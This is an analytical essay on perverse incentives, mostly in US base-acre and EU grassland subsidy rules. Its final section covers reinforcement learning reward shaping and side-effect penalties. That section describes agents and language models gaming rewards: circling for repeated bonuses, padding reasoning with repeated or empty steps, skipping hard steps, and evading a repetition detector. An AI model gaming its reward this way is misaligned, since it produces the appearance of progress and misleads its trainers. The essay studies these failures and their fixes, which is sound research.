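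The United States objected that, on this reasoning, a government would have to keep paying farmers who grew opium poppies. The judges replied that a government may still ban a crop, and that growing vegetables on cotton base acres was legal. They upheld the finding that neither the payments of the 1996 act nor the direct payments that replaced them in 2002 were decoupled income support. The EU's 2003 regulation had a similar exclusion for fruit, vegetables and most potatoes, but the EU later removed the exclusion.

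The ruling concerned the payments' design, and a payment can fail a design test while having little effect on output. According to a report reproduced by the campaign site Our World Is Not for Sale, the US ambassador to the WTO, Linnet Deily, pointed out that the panel and Appellate Body had rejected Brazil's claim that direct payments contributed to a significant fall in cotton prices. Bhaskar and Beghin note that the OECD defines decoupling by its effects, so a payment is fully decoupled only if it does not influence recipients' production decisions.

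### Land kept in agricultural condition

To collect Europe's single farm payment, a farmer needed enough eligible land, which excluded forest and land in non-agricultural use. Under the Council's 2003 regulation, the farmer had to keep the eligible land in good agricultural and environmental condition, which included stopping unwanted vegetation from spreading, but did not have to produce anything on it.

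Suppose the payment is €200 a hectare, and cutting the grass on a remote hillside costs €60 a hectare and produces no hay worth selling. If the payment is unconditional, the farmer leaves the grass uncut. If it requires a cut, mowing leaves the farmer €140 a hectare better off than not mowing. Rules that exclude scrub from the eligible area can similarly encourage farmers to clear it. If inspectors deduct one hectare of gorse from a field, the farmer loses €200 a year, so clearing it for €500 pays for itself in two and a half years.

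The government may want farmers to mow, since the rule was partly meant to keep them from abandoning land. Clearing scrub is harder to justify, because the same regulation required member states to protect landscape features. Paying only for land that looks farmed can therefore work against another rule in the same scheme.

Conservation groups in Ireland have blamed eligibility rules for encouraging farmers to burn and clear gorse. In the Baltic states, critics have called landowners who have their grass cut only to collect the subsidy "sofa farmers". These complaints are consistent with the arithmetic, but they do not show how much scrub or grass farmers would have cut anyway. Measuring that would require comparing similar land inside and outside the scheme, or land just before and after a change in the rules.

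### Effects that need no condition

Researchers studying the effect of an eligibility rule have to separate it from the effect of the money itself, which can influence production even without conditions.

A richer farmer may be more willing to plant a crop with a higher but less certain return. A payment that rises when prices fall also works as insurance. Bhaskar and Beghin's review describes a 1998 simulation by Hennessy of a corn farm with price-dependent support. Output rose by at most 2.75%, and the insurance effect was much larger than the effect of greater wealth. Fixed payments don't provide this insurance, and other studies in the review find that they have a smaller effect through risk. For instance, Young and Westcott estimated that the fixed payments of the 1996 act increased the area of the main supported crops by at most 2%.

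Roe, Somwaru and Diao built a model of the American economy in which farmers have limited access to credit. In the model, the payments raised farm output by at most 0.18%, and the effect disappeared in the long run. One study found that farmers who received fixed payments worked more on the farm and less elsewhere, but another found no significant change in farm work.

The payments also help some farms cover their fixed costs and stay in business. According to two studies in the review, 3% to 6% of the farmers they modelled would have left farming without the payments. Land prices responded much more clearly than output did. Goodwin, Mishra and Ortalo-Magné found that each extra dollar of yearly payment raised the value of an acre by about $4 to $5. This effect requires the payment to be attached to land, but it doesn't require any condition on what the land grows.

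Most of these figures come from models that include one effect at a time. Bhaskar and Beghin conclude that the effects on production are widespread but generally small, and leave open whether the combined effect would be substantial.

A regression can measure the total effect of payments on planting. Goodwin and Mishra compared farms in the Corn Belt from 1998 to 2001 and found that 10% more in fixed payments was associated with roughly 0.2% to 0.4% more land in corn, soybeans or wheat, though the wheat result was not statistically significant. They could not identify the cause, because their measures of wealth, risk and debt explained little of the difference. Farmers in those years may also have been planting for the 2002 update, and Hendricks and Sumner point out that such regressions combine the effect of expected updating with all the others. The small total suggests that the incentive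 to plant for an update was also small on these farms, but the regression cannot measure that incentive separately.

### New base acres in 2025

Congress ended direct payments in 2014 but kept base acres for two programmes that pay when crop prices or revenues fall. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law of 4 July 2025, authorised the next net expansion of base acres, of up to 30 million. That would add up to about 11% to the existing 274.0 million, a figure from RaFF (2026), a farm policy centre at the University of Missouri.

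CropWatch's *New Base Acres Available for Qualifying Farms* explains that the calculation uses plantings from 2019 to 2023. Officials take a farm's average area of covered crops (those the programmes support), including land the farmer meant to plant but could not. They add the average area of other crops, up to 15% of the farm. If the total exceeds the farm's existing base, the difference is eligible.

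For example, a 1,000-acre farm with 500 base acres might have planted an average of 600 acres of covered crops and 200 acres of other crops. Officials would count the 600 acres and 150 of the 200, for a total of 750, so the farm could gain 250 base acres. To qualify, it must have planted a covered crop, or tried to, during the years used for the average. If eligible farms nationwide qualify for more than 30 million acres, each farm's increase is reduced proportionately, according to San Saba News' *USDA announces base acre increase opportunity*.

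In May 2026, a senior official at the US Department of Agriculture said that owners would soon receive notices and the department would add the new base acres automatically unless an owner refused within 90 days. Farm Futures' *USDA set to add 30 million additional base acres* (2026) reports that the new totals apply from the 2026 crop.

The law only adds base, so farmers who planted less than their base lose nothing, and farmers cannot exchange one crop's existing base for another's, as they could in 2002. If farmers expect a future law to work the same way, they have little to gain from replacing soybeans with corn on land that already has a base. They gain more by expanding their total cropped area beyond their existing base, for example by ploughing up pasture. The allowance for other crops weakens this incentive for some farms, because up to 15% of the farm can count without being planted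 with a covered crop.

The 2025 law could have affected what farmers planted from 2019 to 2023 only if they expected such a law at the time. But it rewarded those who had planted more than their base acres. New base acres are also becoming harder to explain as a correction of old records. Congressional Budget Office estimates imply that the country will have more base acres than planted acres, according to Agri-Pulse's *Corn, soybeans projected to dominate new base acres*.

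### Why a promise not to update is hard to believe

Congress could remove the incentive if farmers were sure that the base would never change again. Before planting, Congress wants farmers to ignore future subsidies. But once the crops are planted, updating the base cannot affect that year's planting, and the update pleases farmers who plant more acres than their base. Hendricks and Sumner trace the analysis of this problem to the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who showed in 1977 that a government cannot plan policy well if it ignores how people act on the policy changes they expect.

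When a law bases payments on past years, farmers cannot raise their payments by changing what they plant after it is announced. This approach worked well in 1996 because the freeze was a surprise. But each later use of past plantings gives farmers evidence that the current season may also count toward future payments, and Sumner argued that the 2002 update probably made them expect another. Public debate adds to that expectation. A 2024 Senate proposal, made a year before the budget law, would have let "underserved producers" add base acres where their recent plantings exceeded their existing base (*Senate Farm Bill Summary*, 2024).

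An outside rule might make the promise more credible. The WTO's definition of decoupled support requires a "defined and fixed base period", and Brazil argued that the 2002 update broke this requirement. The Appellate Body did not decide this because it had already ruled against the payments over their restrictions on planting fruit and vegetables. Bhaskar and Beghin recommend that eligibility should not change once a decoupled programme has begun. Congress could write this rule into a farm act, but a later Congress could repeal it.

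## Age limits and reference dates that lead farmers to plough grassland

Once a field counts as permanent grassland under the EU's five-year rule, farmers face limits on turning it back into cropland. The rule is intended to protect old grassland, but it gives farmers who want to avoid those limits a reason to plough their fields before the five years are up.

### What changes after five years

The limits come mainly from GAEC 1, the first of the EU's standards of good agricultural and environmental condition. It requires each member state to maintain the ratio of permanent grassland to all farmland, measured against 2018. Before the 2025 reform, if the ratio fell by more than 5%, the state had to order some or all of the farmers who had converted permanent grassland to restore it. If permanent grassland covered 40% of farmland in 2018, for example, the limit was 38%. States can apply the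 ratio to the whole country, to a region or even to each farm.

GAEC 1 does not itself forbid a farmer to plough a particular field of permanent grassland, but the farmer may later have to restore the grass. If the ratio covers the whole country, whether that happens depends mostly on what other farmers do. The subsidy on the field can be the same in the sixth year as in the fifth, but the farmer can no longer switch the field to crops later without that risk.

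Tenants have another reason to avoid the change. According to a parliamentary question published by the Bundestag, Germany's Federal Court of Justice has ruled that farmers who keep grass on land they rented as arable must return it to arable condition after five years at the latest, or the owner may claim damages.

### Resetting the clock

Suppose a farmer sows grass in 2020 on a field that used to grow wheat. The field counts as arable land from 2020 to 2024 and becomes permanent grassland in 2025, unless the farmer ploughs and resows it first. Doing so in late 2024 restarts the count and keeps the field arable for another five years. The best time to plough is just before the limit, because ploughing earlier gives up part of the current five years. By ploughing three times, a farmer could keep a field in grass for twenty years without it becoming permanent grassland.

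Bringing a field into the crop rotation restarts the count in every member state, and each state may decide that ploughing, tilling or reseeding with different types of grass restarts it too. In states that have done so, the farmer can put the field straight back into grass. Elsewhere, the farmer has to bring it back into the rotation, which may cost more.

In an invented example, ploughing and resowing a hectare costs a farmer €350, including the grass lost while the new growth establishes. The farmer has no plans to grow crops there, but keeping the land classed as arable is worth €120 a year, or €600 over five years, because maize might become profitable and arable land is easier to let. Ploughing just before the limit therefore leaves the farmer €250 better off.

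With the same subsidy and no age limit, ploughing would cost the farmer €350 with no gain in return. The rule has therefore reintroduced an incentive to plough, much as a bonus does when an AI system can collect it repeatedly by going round in a loop. A neighbour who values arable status at only €60 a year would gain €300 from ploughing but lose €350, so the neighbour leaves the field alone and it becomes permanent grassland.

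Officials accept that farmers do this. LfULG, the state agriculture office in Saxony, writes that farmers often ploughed such fields shortly before the five years ran out, which made extra work for farmers and the administration and was ecologically counterproductive. It is harder to find out how often this happened. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which explains the proposed reform, describes farmers ploughing only to avoid the permanent grassland designation. Officials could not estimate the administrative savings from changing the rule, partly because they lacked data on how much grassland of each age there was and how many farmers had it.

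### Ploughing before an announced date

A reference date can also lead farmers to plough. Suppose a government announces that it will restrict the conversion of any land that is permanent grassland on a date three years away. A farmer who might want to grow crops on a pasture one day can keep that choice open by ploughing it now. The farmer has to do this only once, but the field may then stay in crops, whereas a farmer who ploughs to stay under an age limit usually returns the field to grass. The announced date also gives farmers a reason to plough old pasture, which has long since passed any age limit.

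Farmers who expect the government to update the grassland baseline have a reason to keep less grass, just as farmers who expect an update of American base acres have a reason to plant more of a crop. The incentive is strongest if the government sets a separate baseline for each farm, because every hectare the farmer ploughs lowers that farm's requirement. With a national baseline, one farmer's ploughing hardly changes the requirement, but it still takes the field out of the protected category.

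English farmers faced this situation from 2011, when the farming press reported plans for an EU measure that would limit losses of permanent grassland from a baseline year. Successive drafts put the baseline in 2014 or 2015, which gave farmers time to plough beforehand. Pinches and Chaplin (2014) looked for signs that they had done so in *Recent losses of permanent grassland*, a study for Natural England, the government's conservation agency. They combined subsidy claims with the agency's own records. One set of records covered applications under environmental rules to plough or intensify uncultivated land. Another followed fields whose conservation agreements had ended, to see whether farmers then ploughed them.

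| Evidence from England | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent grassland on which farmers claimed subsidy | 3,450,000 ha in 2011 | 3,392,000 ha in 2013 |
| Applications to plough or intensify uncultivated land | 128 a year on average over the previous ten years | 234 in 2012 |
| Enquiries about ploughing permanent grassland | 575 in 2010 | 1,005 in 2012 |
| Tip-offs about farmers ploughing it | 23 in 2010 | 51 in 2012 |

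The loss of 58,000 hectares in two years was about 1.7% of the total. Farmers ploughed a much larger share of the land that had recently been cropland. Under two older conservation schemes, the government had paid farmers to turn arable fields into grass, and they ploughed 13% of this land when their agreements ended between 2006 and 2013. In the larger scheme, the share peaked at 18% in 2011. The low-input grassland in the same schemes was more likely to have environmental value, and farmers ploughed 1% or less of it.

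The area figures show how much grassland disappeared, but they are weak evidence of why, because cereal prices were high in the same years. Between 2005 and 2008, the claimed area fell by 153,000 hectares, a faster yearly loss than after 2011, and Pinches and Chaplin link part of that fall to very high cereal prices. From 2011 to 2012, dairy farms had the largest percentage loss of the main farm types, and they could save on expensive feed by growing their own fodder crops.

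The enquiries are better evidence of motive. Nearly every caller mentioned the EU reform and the possibility of no longer being free to plough, though people who call a regulator are not a random sample of farmers. Natural England's advisers attributed the ploughing in Devon to the reform, but in Norfolk mostly to farmers restructuring their businesses to profit from crops. The timing does not fit perfectly either, because in one of the two conservation schemes the share of former cropland that farmers ploughed peaked in 2010, a year before the press reports.

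Pinches and Chaplin conclude that the threat of new restrictions was probably a significant cause, alongside cereal prices. But a government statistician they cite thought prices were the likely cause, and that the expected rules might have added to the ploughing. To separate the two effects, a study would need to compare these fields with similar ones that faced the same prices but not the expected rule. The reform also gave farmers some reason to keep their grass, because its other requirements applied to arable land and grew with the arable area.

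The final law of 2013 mostly used the permanent grassland of 2012 as its baseline. This removed much of the reward for ploughing later, but by then farmers had spent two years reading about drafts with future reference dates. Pinches and Chaplin also point out that each new EU farm programme can reset the baseline, so that earlier losses no longer count. Farmers who expect a reset may see a reason to plough before the next programme.

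### The reform of 2025

In May 2025, the Commission proposed letting member states raise the age limit from five years to seven. It also proposed letting the grassland ratio fall by 10% instead of 5% before a state had to act. The Commission wanted farms that keep grass in their rotation for more than five years to be able to do so without ploughing early. It argued that a higher age limit would also focus protection on older grassland, which is less likely to change use.

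The longer period helps farmers who would have ploughed after six or seven years anyway. Its effect on those who plough only to keep arable status is less clear. The table continues the invented example, with one farmer who values arable status at €120 a year and a neighbour who values it at €60.

| Rule | Gain from ploughing if arable status is worth €120 a year | Gain from ploughing if it is worth €60 a year |
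|---|---|---|
| No age limit | −€350 | −€350 |
| Five-year limit | 600 − 350 = +€250 | 300 − 350 = −€50 |
| Seven-year limit | 840 − 350 = +€490 | 420 − 350 = +€70 |
| Arable land keeps its status permanently | −€350 | −€350 |

Under the seven-year limit, the first farmer ploughs five times in 35 years instead of seven. But the neighbour, who let the field become permanent grassland under the five-year limit, now finds it worthwhile to plough, because each ploughing keeps the field's arable status for seven years instead of five. Whether the longer limit reduces ploughing overall depends on how many farmers of each kind there are.

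The wider margin for the ratio should weaken the incentive for both. A state is less likely to order farmers to restore grass, so they gain less by avoiding permanent status. But GAEC 1 then protects existing permanent grassland less well.

Parliament's agriculture committee adopted its own version in September 2025, according to the European Parliament's *First vote on simplification of EU agriculture laws*. The committee wanted to define permanent grassland by a period of at least seven years, partly to discourage farmers from ploughing just before the period ended. It also wanted the definition to take account of whether land was classed as arable on 1 January 2023. Farmers could not plough to change how their land was classed on that date, because it had already passed.

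On 10 November 2025, negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed to move the reference date to 1 January 2026, about seven weeks later. Parliament approved the deal on 16 December. In principle, the new date gave farmers with permanent grassland a reason to turn it into arable land before the new year, but they had only a few weeks of winter to do it and did not yet know whether their country would use the date.

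### What is binding and what member states may choose

The resulting Regulation (EU) 2025/2649 keeps five years as the standard period and gives member states three choices (Council of the European Union, 2025). They may use seven years instead. They may still count ploughing, tilling or reseeding as restarting the period. They also "may decide" that land classed as arable on 1 January 2026 stays arable, even if it remains in grass beyond the five or seven years.

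Under the legal text, arable land keeps its status only where the member state decides to apply the reference date. Elsewhere, grass still becomes permanent after five years, and farmers have the same reason to plough as before. Several public accounts leave out this choice. The summary in the European Parliament's *Amending certain CAP Regulations as regards the conditionality system* (2025) presents the new rules as a guarantee that such land will keep its status, and Farmers Weekly's *EU farmers to benefit from simplified CAP rules* reports that arable land "will keep that status".

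A state that uses the date must ensure that it does not affect multi-year environmental commitments that farmers have already signed. Farmers should also be able to opt out, so that their grass can still become permanent. This opt-out is in the recitals, the explanatory part of the law, which the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reproduces. The clause that creates the date rule does not include it.

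*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/177* (2026) requires a member state that exceeds the 10% limit on the fall in the ratio to order farmers to restore or establish grassland, with some exceptions. Land that farmers restore under such an order counts as permanent grassland from the first day, so they have no five-year period to restart.

Certified organic farmers now count as complying with GAEC 1 on their organic land, whatever the age of their grass. This should give them less reason to plough grass before it reaches the age limit.

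### Germany's use of the fixed date

Germany decided to apply the reference date. In May 2026, Baden-Württemberg's agriculture ministry announced that farmers would no longer need to plough grass just to keep the land's arable status (MLR Baden-Württemberg, 2026). The change applies from 1 January 2026. According to LfULG, it covers even fields in their sixth year of grass, which would otherwise have become permanent grassland in 2026.

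To keep a field under the old rule, farmers had to mark it in their subsidy application by 30 September 2026, according to *Neue Stichtagsregelung* (2026), a newsletter from Landkreis Spree-Neiße, a district in Brandenburg. Guidance from Landkreis Oberhavel, another Brandenburg district, shows why some farmers would want to do this. It describes a farm that plans to permanently stop growing crops on an erosion-prone field and apply for grassland support. Unless the farmer marks the field by the deadline, it can never become permanent grassland and so won't qualify for that support.

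Before the reform, grass on arable land became protected unless the farmer ploughed it. In Germany, it now becomes protected only if the farmer asked for the old rule. Farmers have most reason to ask if they intend to keep the grass anyway and can earn grassland subsidies on it, so the permanent grassland that still develops will probably be the land that was least likely to be ploughed even without protection.

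### What the fixed date gains and loses

Farmers no longer gain anything under the grassland rule by ploughing land that was arable on 1 January 2026. In the example, both farmers would lose €350 by ploughing, so both leave the grass alone and carbon can keep building up in the soil. But if maize becomes profitable in 2035, both can plough grass that is by then more than ten years old, and GAEC 1 will not prevent it. Under the five-year limit, the neighbour's field would have become permanent grassland by then.

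Which rule keeps more carbon in the soil depends on how many farmers kept ploughing to restart the count, how many let their fields become permanent grassland, and how often those who are now free to plough will do so. The Commission's missing data on the age of grassland would have helped to estimate the first two numbers.

New permanent grassland also affects the ratio. Pinches and Chaplin thought that part of a small increase in permanent grassland on English cereal farms might have come from temporary grass reaching five years old. Where the fixed date applies, fields that pass five years no longer offset permanent grassland that other farmers plough.

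German authorities already had a narrower remedy. Rheinland-Pfalz's *Merkblatt Entstehung u Erhalt von DGL 2026* (2026) explains that if a farmer turned arable land into grass under an environmental contract, the land kept its arable status while the contract lasted, so the farmer did not lose the right to return to crops by joining. This removed the reason to plough during the contract, but it did not help farmers who kept grass without one.

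The fixed date also works only as long as farmers believe it will last. German officials tell them their land will stay arable permanently, but the current EU farm programme ends in 2027, and a later law could protect long-standing grass again. A farmer who expects such a law has a reason to plough before it takes effect, as English farmers did after 2011.

No data on the effects of the date rule had turned up by early October 2026, days after the German deadline for opting out. A German count for 2025, published by the Bundestag, found that permanent grassland had grown by an average of 0.77 percentage points, but the rule did not yet apply that year. A useful test would compare how often farmers plough four- and five-year-old grass in countries that adopted the date and in countries that kept the old rule. Even a clear fall in ploughing would show only the early benefit, because the loss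 of protection matters only when farmers want the land for crops again.

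## Progress bonuses and side-effect penalties in reinforcement learning

A farmer who ploughs a field every five years keeps its arable status. Similarly, if a designer gives a reinforcement learning agent a bonus for progress, the agent may be able to undo the progress, repeat it and get the bonus again.

Designers add progress bonuses because many tasks give a reward only at the end. An agent that begins by acting at random may never reach that reward, and then it has nothing to learn from. Researchers call the extra rewards along the way reward shaping.

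### Bonuses that an agent can collect again

Randløv and Alstrøm, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). It earned a reward on the part of each lap that took it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

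OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more on average than human players without needing to finish the race, even though it caught fire and crashed into other boats.

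Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a shaping reward, but OpenAI had not added them to help the agent learn. OpenAI used the game's score as the whole reward, and its researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race.

A small example shows when an agent gets more reward from circling than from finishing its task. The agent starts at A, can move to B and back, and can finish from B. Moving from A to B earns a bonus of 1, returning earns 0 and finishing earns 4. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor *γ* of 0.9, so a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value and a reward two steps away for 81%.

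If the agent finishes at once, it earns 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. If it moves back and forth forever, it earns the bonus on every second step, which is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. The agent therefore keeps moving back and forth instead of finishing. Without the bonus, finishing would be worth 3.6 and looping would be worth nothing.

The designer could raise the reward for finishing, and anything above about 4.74 would be enough here, but this does not always work. In an example of Klassen's without discounting, the agent loses 1 on every move, gains an extra 3 for each move towards the goal and gets 100 for reaching it. Moving forward and then back gives a net gain of 1, so by repeating the two moves the agent can eventually collect more than any fixed reward for finishing.

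### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives each state *s*, meaning each situation the agent can be in, a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives the bonus

*γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

According to the theorem, bonuses of this form are the only ones that leave the best policy unchanged in every environment.

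In the example, let the potential be 1 at B and 0 at A and at the finish. The agent then earns 0.9 for moving to B and loses 1 for returning to A. The loss comes one step later, when it counts for 0.9, so a lap earns nothing in total. The agent also loses 1 when it leaves B to finish, so the last move earns 3 instead of 4. The total for finishing is 0.9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.6, the same as with no bonus.

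| Reward rule | Finish at once | Loop forever |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 3.6 | 0 |
| 1 for each move to B | 4.6 | 5.26 |
| 1 for each move to B, −1 for each return | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Potential-based bonus | 3.6 | 0 |

Taking back the full bonus when the agent returns almost works, but discounting leaves a gain of 0.1 on every lap. The agent in the example would still finish, but if it could not, it would move back and forth for that small gain.

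The proof uses the same cancellation. The agent receives a state's potential when it arrives and gives it back when it leaves, and *γ* makes the two amounts equal after discounting. Over *T* steps, everything cancels except *γ*ᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the first state and *s*_T the last. If the potential is zero at the end, the total bonus is −Φ(*s*₀) whatever the agent does. Klassen's slides show that the ranking of near-best policies also stays the same, because for any policy the bonus lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount.

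Giving a bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which route the agent chooses. Suppose the agent could also finish directly from A for 4. Without a bonus, it would do so, because going through B is worth only 3.6. A single bonus of 1 for reaching B raises the value of that route to 4.6, so the agent takes it instead. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, draws the same distinction. It adds that a bonus given at every step is worse in tasks that end, because it can encourage the agent to delay finishing.

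Designers who know more about a task can change its reward in more ways without changing the best policies. The second half of Ng and colleagues' theorem applies only when nothing further is assumed about the environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes every change to a reward that preserves the best policies.

A bonus that never changes the best policy can still make learning much faster. It helps most when a state's potential is close to the reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. According to Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, adding such a bonus has the same effect on learning as giving the agent better starting estimates of each action's value. The agent can then correct those estimates through experience.

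The theorem also implies that a potential-based bonus preserves the faults of the original reward. Such a bonus for progress around the CoastRunners course would leave circling in the lagoon as the best policy, because the game's score already favoured it. OpenAI would have had to change the score itself, for instance by using human feedback, which it suggested might have prevented the circling.

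### Penalties for side effects

Designers also use penalties to stop an agent from damaging things that the task reward leaves out. They cannot list every vase in advance, so one approach is to penalise changes to the agent's surroundings in general. The agent then receives

*R* − *β* · *d*(*s*, *b*),

where *R* is the task reward, *s* is the current state and *b* is the baseline, the state used for comparison. The function *d* measures the difference between them, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied how the choice of baseline can give the agent new reasons to act. Two of their examples involve objects on a conveyor belt, and the numbers below are invented.

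The simplest baseline for a side-effect penalty is the starting state. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for crossing a restaurant in which a belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, and loses 5 points if the room no longer matches its starting state. When the customer eats the sushi, the robot loses those 5 points for a change it did not cause. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, and lose only 1 point for the effort. The robot therefore scores higher by removing the dish, which it would have no reason to do without the penalty.

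An inaction baseline avoids this by using the state that would exist if the robot had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot isn't penalized for letting that happen. But suppose a vase on the belt is going to fall and break, and the robot earns 10 points as soon as it takes the vase off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a side effect and brings a 5-point penalty. The robot can keep its reward and avoid the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

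A stepwise baseline compares the outcome of each action the robot takes with the outcome of doing nothing at that step. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays safe if the robot does nothing, so the robot loses points for putting it back.

| Baseline | Leave the sushi | Take the sushi | Keep the vase safe | Put the vase back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 | 10 − 1 − 5 = 4 |
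| Inaction since the start | 10 | 10 − 1 − 5 = 4 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Stepwise | 10 | 10 − 1 − 5 = 4 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 5 − 1 − 5 = −1 |

The stepwise baseline leads to the right choice in both cases, but the robot still loses 5 points for rescuing the vase. If the rescue earned less than 5 points, the robot would let the vase break. The forecast also has to extend to the point when the vase would have broken, because just after the rescue the vase would be intact with or without it.

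Preventing the robot from undoing its useful work can also prevent it from cleaning up after itself. Suppose the robot opens the front door to run an errand, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The robot receives a stepwise penalty for the vase when it opens the door. At the next step, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so closing the door changes the outcome and brings another penalty. The inaction baseline would have given the robot a reason to close the door.

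Designers also have to decide what doing nothing means, because it is safe for a parked robot to do nothing for a moment but not for a car on a motorway. They also need a measure of difference that distinguishes a broken vase from a moved chair. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues used relative reachability, which counts the situations that the agent could have reached from the baseline but now can't, or can reach only more slowly. They tested their penalties in small grid worlds, where a program can calculate this exactly, so their results are better evidence about the incentives than about how well such penalties would work in a real house.

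### Language models and rewards for each reasoning step

Language models usually solve a mathematics problem by writing their reasoning in steps before giving an answer. Checking only the answer gives one reward for the whole text and does not show which step went wrong. Some developers therefore train a process reward model, which scores every step. Depending on how the developer combines these scores, the language model can then raise its reward by writing more or fewer steps.

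In an invented example, a solution has two routine steps that score 0.9 each and a hard step with a mistake that scores −0.5.

| Way of combining the scores | Original solution | Repeat a routine step | Leave out the hard step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Worst step | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 |

If the step scores are added up, each repeated step earns another 0.9, just as hitting the same targets again earns more points in CoastRunners. Scoring by the worst step removes the gain from repeating, but all three methods reward a model for skipping the part that is hard for it.

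*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports both effects in a model with 7 billion parameters trained on mathematics problems. With summed scores, the model learned to write introductory "thinking" steps without solving anything. Training collapsed by the 25th update, and by the 80th the average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%.

Scoring by the worst step kept training stable for much longer, but at update 270 the model's real accuracy dropped sharply while its reward rose. It had begun to write replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed.

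Checking the final answer on about 800 of the 8,000 problems helped. A model trained this way remained stable and averaged 53.3% across five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for one trained only on answer checks for all 8,000. Nearly all of that advantage came from one benchmark, so the experiment is better evidence that a few answer checks stabilise training than that they produce a stronger model.

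Answer checks do not rule out repetition, however. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards for a related model, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker still accepted, and training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the reward from solutions flagged by a repetition detector hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed.

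Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) show in *ScalePRM* how small changes in the reward formula can push a model in opposite directions. One of their rewards gave 40% of its weight to the share of steps judged correct and 60% to the verdict on the whole solution. A solution with three of four steps correct earns 0.30 from the first part. Splitting each correct step into three makes nine of ten steps correct and raises that to 0.36. Their model learned to break simple operations into many small steps, and this reward performed worst of those they compared.

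Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The model then put its whole solution into a single step, which earned the full point. Without strict rules on format, models also added an unrelated problem they had already solved, and the reward model graded that one instead. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by allowing only one answer and nothing after it.

The simplest reward used only the verdict on the whole solution, and the model trained on it averaged 41.1% on three benchmarks. The best result, 44.0%, came from updating the model only on steps whose scores agreed with the outcome of the whole solution. This method also led the model to pad its solutions unless extra steps were penalised.

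Rewards for written criticism and for length have caused the same problem. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned reward for matching the criticisms that people had made of an answer. When the reward depended on the share of human criticisms the model covered, it wrote far too many. A measure that also accounted for irrelevant criticisms worked for longer, until the model began to repeat identical ones. The researchers then told the grader to check for repetition first. *Chart-RVR* (2025) reports that a model rewarded for longer reasoning about charts wrote identical, redundant steps. To fix this, the researchers gave half the length reward at 100 tokens (short pieces of text) and the rest at a higher threshold, and gave none for long runs of blank lines.

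Some designers let the final answer override the step scores. In a reward described in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a correct answer earns 1 however many steps precede it. Other solutions can earn partial credit for their reasoning, which models often try to exploit by repeating early steps they have already got right. A solution that repeats itself without reaching the correct answer therefore loses 0.3.

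A reward for steps does not always produce padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a model that earned 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, it wrote about six lines on average. Correct solutions had more lines than incorrect ones, and a larger share of their lines contained arithmetic, which suggests the extra lines were not padding. This may be because lines after the third earned nothing extra. The researchers note that their check could have missed subtler tricks.

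Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) returned to potentials in *Linking Process to Outcome*. They trained a reward model to estimate *h*, the chance that a step is wrong if all the earlier steps were right. Their potential is the logarithm of the estimated chance that all the reasoning so far is correct, which makes the reward for each step log(1 − *h*). This reward is never above zero, so repeating a correct step cannot raise the total. If *h* is 0.1 for one step and 0.2 for the next, the rewards are about −0.11 and −0.22. Their sum is log(0.72), and 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8) is the estimated chance that both steps are right.

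In experiments, this reward worked about as well as checking the answers, while older step rewards kept rising as accuracy fell. But the potential is not zero at the end, so the 1999 theorem does not guarantee that the best policy gives correct answers. Padding no longer increases the reward, but the model can still earn more by giving wrong answers that the reward model scores highly.

Cancelling the reward for padding does not penalise it, which is a drawback when long answers take a lot of computation to produce. *SHAPE* (2026) therefore lowers the discount factor for longer stretches of reasoning. This deducts roughly (1 − *γ*)Φ(*s*) from the reward, so a stretch that begins at a potential of 0.8 with a discount factor of 0.95 loses about 0.04. The deduction deliberately changes the best policy to favour shorter solutions. *SHAPE* includes a proof that correct solutions of any length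 still receive more reward than incorrect ones, so the model cannot gain by giving a short wrong answer.

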